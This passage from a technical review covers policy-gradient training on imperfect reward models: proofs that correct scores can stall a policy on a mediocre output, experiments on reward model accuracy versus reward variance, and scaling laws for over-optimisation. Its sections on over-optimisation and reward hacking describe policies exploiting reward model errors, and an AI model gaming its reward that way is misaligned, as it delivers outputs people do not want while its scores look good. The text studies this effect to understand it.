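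However, the wrong scores give worse results early in training. They lower the average ground truth reward slightly in the first three steps, and after ten steps it is 0.67, compared with 0.75 under the correct scores. The wrong scores produce the higher average from the eleventh step. The error therefore helps only a developer who trains for long enough and wants more than the mediocre output.

Starting reward variance would not predict this result, since it is 0.75 under the correct scores and 0.19 under the wrong ones. Shang and colleagues point out that in their theorem, too, the correct reward has the higher variance at first, but that variance collapses as the policy settles on the mediocre output.

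Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain what keeps the policy there. Outputs worse than the mediocre one pull the average below its score, so it still has a positive advantage and keeps gaining. Near a policy that almost always gives the mediocre output, the best output gains on it only if

$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{bad})}\;\ge\;\frac{r(\text{mediocre})-r(\text{bad})}{2\,\big(r(\text{best})-r(\text{mediocre})\big)}.$$

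With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must be 4.5 times as common as the bad one to gain ground. In the example, it starts one seventh as common, so it loses ground until the bad output has nearly disappeared. By then, the best output is also rare, so policy gradient raises its probability very slowly. In Mei and Osband's own example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, policy gradient takes over 7,000 iterations to escape this slow phase.

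### The theorem

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Let $y_\star$ be the best output. Suppose that one mediocre output has a reward above the policy's starting average, and that all other outputs are bad. Let $t_\star$ be the time at which training on the ground truth brings the average ground truth reward within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, with $\epsilon$ small enough that the target lies above the mediocre output's reward. Let $t_\star^{\text{no-med}}$ be the time needed to reach the same target if the proxy gives the mediocre output the lowest score. Under certain conditions on the starting policy,

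$$t_\star\;\ge\;c_1\,\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13},\qquad t_\star^{\text{no-med}}\;\le\;c_2\,\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on $\pi_0(y_\star)$, apart from a negligible effect on $c_2$ through the starting average. As the starting probability of the best output approaches zero, the lower limit on $t_\star$ grows faster than the upper limit on $t_\star^{\text{no-med}}$, so the gap between the two times can exceed any number.

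The proof follows the same steps as the example. Under the ground truth, the mediocre output's logit grows faster than the best output's, and the best output's probability falls. Shang and colleagues show that it keeps falling until the total probability of all outputs other than the mediocre one is at most on the order of $\pi_0(y_\star)^{14/13}$. The gradient is almost zero there, and the policy needs time at least on the order of the inverse of that probability to move away from the mediocre output. Under the proxy, every output except the best has a negative advantage, so the policy moves towards the best output from the start.

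Shang and colleagues' simulations use exact gradients and vary the starting probability of the best output. When the mediocre output keeps its score of 0.8, the policy first concentrates on it and stalls. When the mediocre output scores −1 instead, the policy moves directly to the best output. The gap in training time widens as the best output's starting probability falls. They report similar trends when they estimate the gradient from samples.

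### Errors that do harm

The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one. With enough training, the policy moves to the bad output, which is over-optimisation.

A less obvious harmful error is to give a bad output a mediocre score. Shang and colleagues show this by swapping the roles of the proxy and true rewards in the theorem. Suppose the true rewards in the example are 1, −1 and −1, and the reward model wrongly gives the second output 0.8. The reward model still ranks the best output first, so the policy eventually reaches it, but only after hundreds of steps of producing almost nothing but the bad second output.

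Shang and colleagues distinguish this error from reward hacking because maximising the proxy still leads to the best output. But while the policy is stuck, a developer could hardly tell the two apart. In the example, the average proxy reward rises from 0.18 to about 0.80 in the first 130 steps, while the average ground truth reward falls from −0.90 to −0.98. The developer should stop training in a case of over-optimisation, but with this error more training would eventually help.

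### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers a single prompt and assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also assumes a linear softmax policy. In such a policy, each output has a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector, and the output's logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training changes only the weights. The main theorem also assumes that the outputs' features are unrelated, which makes the policy behave like a tabular one.

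The conditions on the starting policy are narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must start with between 4% and 8% of the probability and the best output with less than about one millionth, which leaves at least 92% for the mediocre output. The three-output example is far outside this range and still shows a long delay, so the conditions probably reflect what the proof requires more than when the effect occurs.

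The proven gap is also small relative to the training times. The two exponents differ by only 1/13, so the best output must become $10^{13}$ times rarer before the guaranteed ratio of the times rises tenfold. With the published constants and a target of 0.9, the lower limit on $t_\star$ exceeds the upper limit on $t_\star^{\text{no-med}}$ only if the best output starts below a probability of about $10^{-78}$. A specific text of several hundred tokens can easily be that improbable, but good answers as a group are usually far more common. The theorem proves that a correct score can cause an arbitrarily long delay, but the simulations are better evidence of how large the delay is in less extreme cases.

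Two related proofs make it less likely that the trap is an artefact of these assumptions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that training can be extremely slow on problems with many successive decisions, even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a single prompt with a tabular policy, and shows that the best outputs needn't be rare at the start. In its construction, they start with a probability of at least one sixth, which then collapses while the average reward rises steadily. Reaching an average reward within $\epsilon$ of the maximum takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

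A KL penalty doesn't prevent this collapse. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the maximum, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only once the best outputs have become extremely rare. They recommend a strong penalty towards a reference policy that developers regularly reset to the latest policy. Each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the latest policy's output probabilities by the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ from the previous section and then normalizes them, so the best output never loses probability. In the three-output example with $\lambda=1$, the best output overtakes the mediocre one after 13 rounds under the correct scores and after two under the wrong ones. A round involves many gradient steps, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the 500 steps above. The wrong, low score still speeds up training, but the correct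 score no longer causes a long stall.

Mei and Osband instead change the update, giving less weight to rare outputs with negative advantages. In the limiting version of their method, which ignores all outputs with negative advantages, the time needed to leave the mediocre output grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the best output's. How much a beneficial error helps therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward model and the policy.

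The same kind of stall can affect language models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for a fallback response and 0 for an error. It reports that policy gradient was so sensitive to the starting policy and the reward values that each combination of model and task needed separate tuning. According to the paper, this happens because a model that almost always falls back receives almost no gradient towards success. Shang and colleagues tested their theory on language models with an experiment on partial credit for incomplete answers and an accuracy measure that ignores some harmless errors.

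### When good and mediocre outputs have features in common

A linear softmax policy can represent the influence of similar answers on each other, which a tabular policy leaves out. Its logit equation gains a term for every other output:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}(y)=\pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of output $y$. The inner product $\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$ is positive if $z$ and $y$ have similar features, zero if their features are unrelated, and negative if their features are opposed.

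Suppose all feature vectors in the three-output example have length 1, and those of the best and mediocre outputs have an inner product of 0.5. Under the correct scores, the push on the best output rises from 0.041 to 0.227, because half of the mediocre output's push carries over to it. The best output's probability then grows from the first step. With an inner product of −0.5, the push falls to −0.145, and the best output loses probability faster than in the original example.

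Shang and colleagues prove corresponding results. If the features are opposed, the delay can be longer, and for some starting policies the average ground truth reward never exceeds the mediocre output's reward, even though the policy could represent the best output. If the features are similar enough and the lengths of their vectors meet certain conditions, the mediocre output doesn't obstruct training. If the features are very similar, a low score for the mediocre output is harmful, because reducing that output's probability also holds down the best output's probability and can keep the policy from ever coming close to the maximum reward.

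They also ran simulations in which the best output started with a probability of 0.05 and the mediocre one with 0.5. The policy stalled near the mediocre output when the outputs' features were unrelated, and stalled more severely when they were opposed. When the features were similar, the policy was drawn less strongly to the mediocre output and reached the best one.

The permanent failure has a precedent in general policy gradient theory. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, study four outputs with two features each and rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. With one assignment of features, policy gradient always reaches the output worth 9. When they swap the features of the outputs worth 8 and 7, a run from the same starting point gets stuck at 8. Only the first assignment allows a weighted sum of the features to rank the outputs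 in the same order as the rewards. They prove that policy gradient reaches the best output if such a weighted sum exists and the features meet one further condition. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) examines the same obstacle, and Shang and colleagues adapted their result on permanent failure from it.

These results make it hard to recommend deliberately low scores for mediocre answers. A proof with one wrong line probably has much in common with the correct proof, so rewarding it may help. A polite refusal probably has less in common with a useful answer, so a fairly high score for refusing is more likely to leave the policy stuck refusing. But nobody can determine these similarities from a preference dataset, and they change as a real network trains, while the theory assumes fixed features.

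### When a harmless error becomes harmful

The guarantee for rare outputs holds only briefly. If $\Delta=2$ and the two policies may differ by at most 0.01, the total initial probability of the wrongly scored outputs must be below about $5\times10^{-7}$ for the guarantee to last one unit of time. For two units, the limit is about $2\times10^{-11}$. The bound is probably pessimistic, but an error on outputs that the policy never writes now may still matter later.

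In a tabular policy, the probability of a rare output grows very slowly even if the reward model scores that output above everything else. Suppose the policy has settled on a good answer, and a bad answer with a probability of one in a million scores 0.1 higher. The bad answer needs about five million units of time to become as likely as the good one. This can happen much faster when outputs share features. A reward model might greatly overrate answers of 3,000 words, which the starting policy never produces. If it also scores 400-word answers slightly above 300-word ones, training on ordinary answers makes longer ones more common, until the policy begins to produce the answers that the reward model overrates.

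Wrong scores below the starting average are safer in this respect, because the average rises during training and the gap widens. But with many prompts and sampled gradients, the average on a single prompt can fall, and an output that used to score below it may then start to gain probability.

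## Controlled experiments with reward models of known accuracy

The proofs rely on reward models designed to make a point, so they don't show how often accuracy is a poor guide to the usefulness of ordinary ones. Three groups of researchers tested this by deliberately varying the accuracy of reward models, training policies on them, and scoring those policies with other reward models. Their findings seem to conflict. In one study, more accurate reward models mostly produced better policies. In another, moderately accurate ones did best, and in the third, accuracy correlated negatively with the policy's improvement.

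### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, combined eight public preference datasets and kept about 112,000 pairs. They made ten versions of the training data, swapping the chosen and rejected outputs in a different share of the pairs in each version, and trained a reward model on each. All ten reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the initial policy. They then used each reward model for best-of-N sampling with 1,280 candidates per prompt and, separately, to train a policy using PPO without a KL penalty.

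Each reward model takes a turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as its proxies, which gives 90 combinations. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark, that the proxy orders as the ground truth does. Policy regret is how much worse a policy trained on the proxy is than one trained on the ground truth. Computing it exactly would require the best possible policy at a given KL divergence, so Wen and colleagues use an estimate, the normalised drop ratio:

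$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{truth}})-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average ground truth reward on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts, and $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. The other two policies come from optimising the proxy and the ground truth with the same settings. If optimising the ground truth raises the reward from 1 to 3 and optimising the proxy raises it to 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. Despite its name, the ratio measures the share of the gain that the proxy preserves, so a higher value means less regret.

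Accuracy predicted this ratio moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.66 and 0.47, which means that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better result in about 83% of comparisons with best-of-N and 73% with PPO. Wen and colleagues also recorded where the policy trained on the most accurate proxy ranked among all nine policies, and averaged the inverse of that rank. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. It would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best result and 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random.

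Proxies with nearly the same accuracy produced clearly different ratios. Some of this scatter probably comes from PPO. Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO experiment with the same reward models to study the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 instead of the earlier 0.61. A penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67, but the score for the most accurate proxy fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

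Differences in the kind of error also matter. Suppose that the proxy's score equals the ground truth score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Under these assumptions, which Wen and colleagues use to predict over-optimisation, the ratio for best-of-N depends only on the accuracy $a$, whatever the value of N:

$$\mathrm{NDR}=\sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

A proxy would keep 31% of the gain at 60% accuracy, 71% at 75% and 95% at 90%, and proxies with equal accuracy would keep equal shares. Wen and colleagues found outliers when they compared their predicted relation with the best-of-N results, so they suspect that some errors were not independent noise. Part of the deviation may also come from the test pairs, because the formula requires accuracy measured on the policy's own outputs, while RewardBench's answers come from other models.

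Swapping which of two reward models serves as the ground truth can change the normalised drop ratio but not the accuracy, because if model A agrees with model B on 80% of pairs, B also agrees with A on 80%. The ratio takes more extreme values under PPO.

Wen and colleagues trained all but one of the ground-truth reward models on data with some labels flipped. They chose the flips so that a training set with 10% flipped labels and one with 25% disagree on 15% of the pairs. A proxy trained on clean labels therefore counts as inaccurate whenever the ground truth is a model trained on noisy labels. This design is acceptable for studying how disagreement between two reward functions carries over to policies. It provides weaker evidence about agreement with people, because human raters don't resemble a model trained on random mistakes. Real reward models also have systematic errors, such as a preference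 for long answers, which random flips don't reproduce.

Wen and colleagues also varied the reward models in more realistic ways and tested them with best-of-N. In one variation, they trained reward models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data, and in another, they trained ten reward models on growing portions of the data. Accuracy predicted the best-of-N results much better across model sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because the reward models trained on different amounts of data agreed with each other too closely.

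The same study tested whether accuracy on the policy's own outputs is a better guide than accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs. For PPO, the Spearman correlation was 0.65 with on-policy pairs and 0.61 with the original pairs. For best-of-N, it was 0.64 with on-policy pairs and 0.75 with the original ones. The advantage under PPO is no larger than the variation between samples of test pairs, so on-policy accuracy was not consistently better. However, this design was unlikely to show a difference, because random flips lower a reward model's on-policy and off-policy accuracy in much the same way.

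### Reward models saved at different stages of training

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train small, medium and large versions of T5, an older family of language models. Their dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, has 3,853 training examples and consists of ambiguous factual questions that require long answers. The reward models were based on Longformer, a network for long texts, and scored an answer's relevance, factuality or completeness.

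Chen and colleagues varied accuracy by using reward models from different points in training. They measured accuracy as the share of test set examples a model classified correctly, not the share of pairs from a policy that it ordered correctly. For each quality, they evaluated the finished policies with a separate reward model.

| Quality | Training steps of the reward models | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the evaluator |
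|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49 to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64 to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44 to 70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues report that, for all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. They present the results as three-dimensional surface plots and state no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much worse the policies trained with the most accurate reward models were. They list a single random seed.

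They argue that policies overfit to highly accurate reward models, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. As support, they compare the best-performing reward model with the most accurate one for each quality, using the small T5 policy. The best-performing model's rewards were higher and more variable for relevance, higher but less variable for factuality, and lower but more variable for completeness. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point also followed a different pattern for each quality. The greater variability for relevance and completeness fits the theorems on reward variance, but the result for factuality contradicts them. The comparisons also don't demonstrate overfitting.

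The way Chen and colleagues selected their results could produce much of the paradox. They evaluated the policies at regular intervals and picked out the best instances. If these evaluations are noisy, the top result will often belong to a reward model other than the most accurate one, because there are more of those. If ten reward models were equally useful and chance alone decided the winner, the most accurate one would miss first place in all nine combinations of quality and policy size 39% of the time. Repeated runs with different seeds would show whether the pattern is more than chance.

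Accuracy also can't be separated from the reward model's training time in this design. A reward model saved after two steps differs from a fully trained one in accuracy and in the size and spread of its scores. The listed settings give only one mean and one standard deviation for normalising scores. If all the saved reward models shared these values, the early ones would have given rewards on a different scale from the later ones.

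The length of policy training could also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues stopped a run when its KL divergence exceeded a threshold, so a reward model that moved the policy quickly could have had fewer training steps. An accurate reward model might need more steps to show its advantage, or it might reach the threshold sooner. Either possibility would be indistinguishable from a harmful effect of accuracy in the reported results.

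The evaluators are another weakness of the experiment, because they were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test and misjudged 22 to 30% of cases. Random mistakes would only make differences between policies harder to detect, but systematic ones could make a worse policy look better. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best choice, but it provides little evidence that lower accuracy is itself an advantage.

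### On-policy training data and a compressed ground truth

Razin and colleagues used the five reward models for Pythia-2.8B described in the first section, which were trained on different mixtures of on-policy and UltraFeedback pairs. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate but with low variance, by multiplying the scores of the ground truth, ArmoRM, by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This keeps the order of the outputs for every prompt but removes almost all of the learning signal from that half.

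| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

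To put the reward models on a common scale, Razin and colleagues sampled ten outputs for each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 outputs. This makes the total variance 1, so the variances in the table are the share that lies between outputs to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter, because its average score varies widely from prompt to prompt. These differences don't affect the policy gradient, since the baseline cancels them. ArmoRM's low normalised variance therefore doesn't mean it separates good answers from bad ones poorly.

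The researchers trained a policy on each reward model with RLOO, using two outputs per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.05, and averaged three runs. They then correlated the six reward models' properties with the policy's improvement after one epoch. An epoch in their software covers only half of the prompts, so the policy had seen half of them once at that point.

Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in ground truth reward. (A Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.) On-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 with the ground truth gain, off-policy accuracy had −0.51, and the average of reward variance and both kinds of accuracy had 0.94. This agrees with the theory that variance determines how fast the proxy reward rises and accuracy determines how much of that rise carries over to the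 ground truth reward.

The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy depends on one reward model, the compressed ground truth, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so an analysis of those five alone could not separate their effects.

There are only six reward models, so the published Spearman correlations are enough to work out the order of their ground truth gains. The reward model with 50% on-policy pairs came first, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%. The compressed ground truth came fifth, and the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs came last. Leaving out the compressed ground truth raises the Spearman correlation between on-policy accuracy and ground truth gain from 0.20 to 0.60, the same as for variance.

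Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. One run fine-tuned the initial policy on UltraFeedback instead of AlpacaFarm, another instruction dataset. A second used a different ground truth reward model, and a third divided each reward model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt. The same calculation gives the following Spearman correlations with ground truth gain after one epoch:

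| Experiment | Variance, all six | Variance, without compressed model | On-policy accuracy, all six | On-policy accuracy, without compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

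When the compressed model is excluded, on-policy accuracy predicted the reward models' order at least as well as variance in every experiment. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs had the lowest on-policy accuracy and came last in every experiment. Off-policy accuracy predicted the order poorly, with negative correlations in all five experiments, with or without the compressed model. These rankings don't account for the error bars, and five reward models are too few for a firm conclusion. But they suggest that the experiments are much stronger evidence against relying on accuracy on a public dataset than against relying on accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

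In the four repetitions, the Pearson correlation between on-policy accuracy and ground truth gain was positive, from 0.05 to 0.42, even with the compressed model included. The correlation for variance fell from 0.83 to between 0.26 and 0.41. For the average of variance and accuracy, it was 0.73 to 0.89 in three of the repetitions and 0.29 in the one with fine-tuning on UltraFeedback. In that repetition, all the reward models except the compressed one had similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference in their gains.

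The compressed ground truth's performance also depends on the setup. It came fifth of six in the first three experiments in the table and third in the other two. Changing only the normalisation moved it from fifth to third. It would probably do even better with GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread and so cancels a constant factor such as 0.001. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, because they used GRPO only with published reward models.

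### When a proxy beats the ground truth

Razin and colleagues also trained a policy directly on ArmoRM. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the ArmoRM score more than training on ArmoRM did. The gap was larger with the Pythia-1B policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. A developer who could use the true reward might therefore get a better policy by training on an imperfect proxy, if training ended early enough.

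The likely reason is that the proxy moves the policy faster. On the common scale, the reward model with only on-policy pairs has about two and a half times ArmoRM's variance. Its errors waste part of each update, but the larger updates more than make up for this at first. The advantage is temporary, because the ground truth reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may later fall.

Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reach a given ground truth reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy. The proxy's advantage when progress is measured in training steps comes from moving the policy further in each step. A developer with little computing time may care more about progress per step, while one who wants to preserve the initial policy's abilities may care more about progress for a given KL divergence.

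### Four published reward models on six policies

Variance and accuracy conflict more sharply in the constructed reward model than they might in practice. In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four published reward models and six initial policies, and trained for one pass through the prompts. The table shows the gain in ground truth reward, with the reward model's on-policy accuracy in brackets.

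| Initial policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.173 (70.5%) | 0.148 (70.0%) | 0.176 (70.0%) | 0.108 (63.9%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.131 (74.1%) | 0.167 (73.5%) | 0.140 (72.0%) | 0.094 (64.3%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.320 (73.7%) | 0.278 (73.7%) | 0.280 (71.6%) | 0.274 (67.6%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 (75.6%) | 0.272 (76.3%) | 0.248 (73.6%) | 0.243 (67.4%) |
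| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 (75.1%) | 0.124 (75.8%) | 0.105 (73.1%) | 0.101 (64.7%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.091 (73.0%) | 0.099 (74.3%) | 0.096 (71.4%) | 0.094 (65.1%) |

No reward model was best for every policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain for Llama-3.2-1B but only the third largest for Pythia-2.8B, and both differences exceed the variation between runs. This supports the theorem that different policies need different reward models. But for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four gains lie within the error bars, and the top two for Pythia-1B are also too close to separate.

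RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward. It never produced the largest gain in ground truth reward, and for four policies it produced the smallest. The policies learned quickly from it, but much of what they learned was wrong because its on-policy accuracy was the lowest for every policy.

On-policy accuracy was a better guide to ground truth gain. For every policy, the reward model that produced the largest gain had the highest on-policy accuracy of the four or was within 0.6 percentage points of the highest. But small differences in accuracy did not reliably show which reward model would produce the larger gain. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the same on-policy accuracy but gains of 0.176 and 0.148. Reward variance doesn't explain the difference, because GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher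 variance but the smaller gain.

The training algorithm also affected which reward model was best. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO for the three policies of about one billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its clear lead, and all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest variance, now clearly led with a gain of 0.131, compared with 0.101 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B.

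### Why the correlations have different signs

In all three studies, the most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy. Whether higher accuracy helped on average depended largely on what else changed with it.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, flipping labels makes a reward model's ranking less reliable, both on-policy and off-policy, and also shrinks the differences between its scores. If clean labels favour one output with a probability of 95%, the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model is 2.9. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the probability to 77% and the score difference to 1.2. Normalising the scores can restore their scale, but it also enlarges any noise in them. Since less accurate reward models in this design are also worse in other respects, a positive correlation is unsurprising.

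Razin and colleagues' design has the opposite effect. Replacing UltraFeedback pairs with on-policy pairs lowers off-policy accuracy while mostly raising on-policy accuracy and variance, so the reward models with the highest off-policy accuracy tend to be the least accurate on the policy's own outputs. Adding a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores lowers the correlation further. Razin and colleagues note that the relation between accuracy and reward gain can vary with the choice of reward models. None of the three groups varied accuracy across trained reward models while holding reward variance constant, which would directly test what accuracy contributes.

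The amount of optimisation also differs. Razin and colleagues calculated their correlations after half a pass through the prompts, when the speed of learning matters most. Wen and colleagues selected from 1,280 candidates or trained with PPO without a KL penalty, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. Accuracy should therefore matter more in their experiment, even with the same reward models.

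## Theory and experiments on longer training against an imperfect reward

Early in training, a policy has little opportunity to exploit its reward model's errors. As training continues, it produces more of the outputs that the reward model overrates, and over-optimisation can begin. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The reward model's errors affect how soon over-optimisation begins, so accuracy matters more in a long training run than in a short one.

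### How ground truth reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a trusted reward model in place of people, as Wen and colleagues and Razin and colleagues later did. Their ground truth was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model by OpenAI. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty.

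They describe the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) The average ground truth reward, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

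The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a larger $\beta$ makes the reward start falling sooner.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the form of the reinforcement learning curve after comparing several on their data. That curve is infinitely steep at $d=0$, so it probably doesn't describe the very beginning of training.

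The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak reward is 1.25 at $d=2.5$, which means choosing among about 1,400 candidates. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the peak reward is 2.5 at $d=5$, but reaching it would take about 200 billion candidates, so over-optimisation in best-of-N would never be a practical concern with such a reward model.

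The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ with a reward of $\beta d$. Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for reward models of all sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The following table shows what this implies for two reward models with $\alpha=1$, again with invented coefficients:

| KL divergence (nats) | Ground truth reward, β = 0.5 | Ground truth reward, β = 0.4 |
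|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| 100 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

At 1 nat, $\log d$ is zero, so both reward models give the same reward. At 25 nats, the better reward model gives almost twice the reward of the worse one. At 100 nats, the policy trained with the worse one has a reward far below where it started. Lowering $\beta$ by a fifth moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats.

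### What changed the curves

Gao and colleagues varied reward model size and the amount of training data, but did not vary accuracy directly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data led to higher ground truth reward and less over-optimisation, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend as they did for size. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve ground truth reward over a single pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

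Gao and colleagues measured reward model quality by the loss on the validation pairs, which is closely related to accuracy. They expected two reward models with equal loss to withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. Their results only weakly support this.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher reward. But its ground truth reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and ground truth reward was similar. This is weak evidence that larger policies don't exploit a reward model sooner, since it comes from only two policy sizes.

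PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked much like stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but its ground truth reward at a given KL divergence didn't measurably improve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

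The curves show averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing from 10 candidates selected "A sponge", which had a ground truth reward of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it selected an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000, one about a pothole (0.55). Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, despite its lower score, so the example also shows a limit of the method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't capture over-optimisation caused by differences between the ground truth model's labels and what people want.

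Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs can delay the decline. If the coefficients stay constant and distances add up, splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final reward by $\beta d\log k$. With $\beta=0.5$ and $d=5$, using two rounds instead of one adds 1.73, but using ten instead of nine adds only 0.26. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains. The formula can't hold for very large $k$, because the fitted curve is not valid over very short distances.

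### Later tests

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reused this design with newer models to study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their ground truth was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 outputs per prompt.

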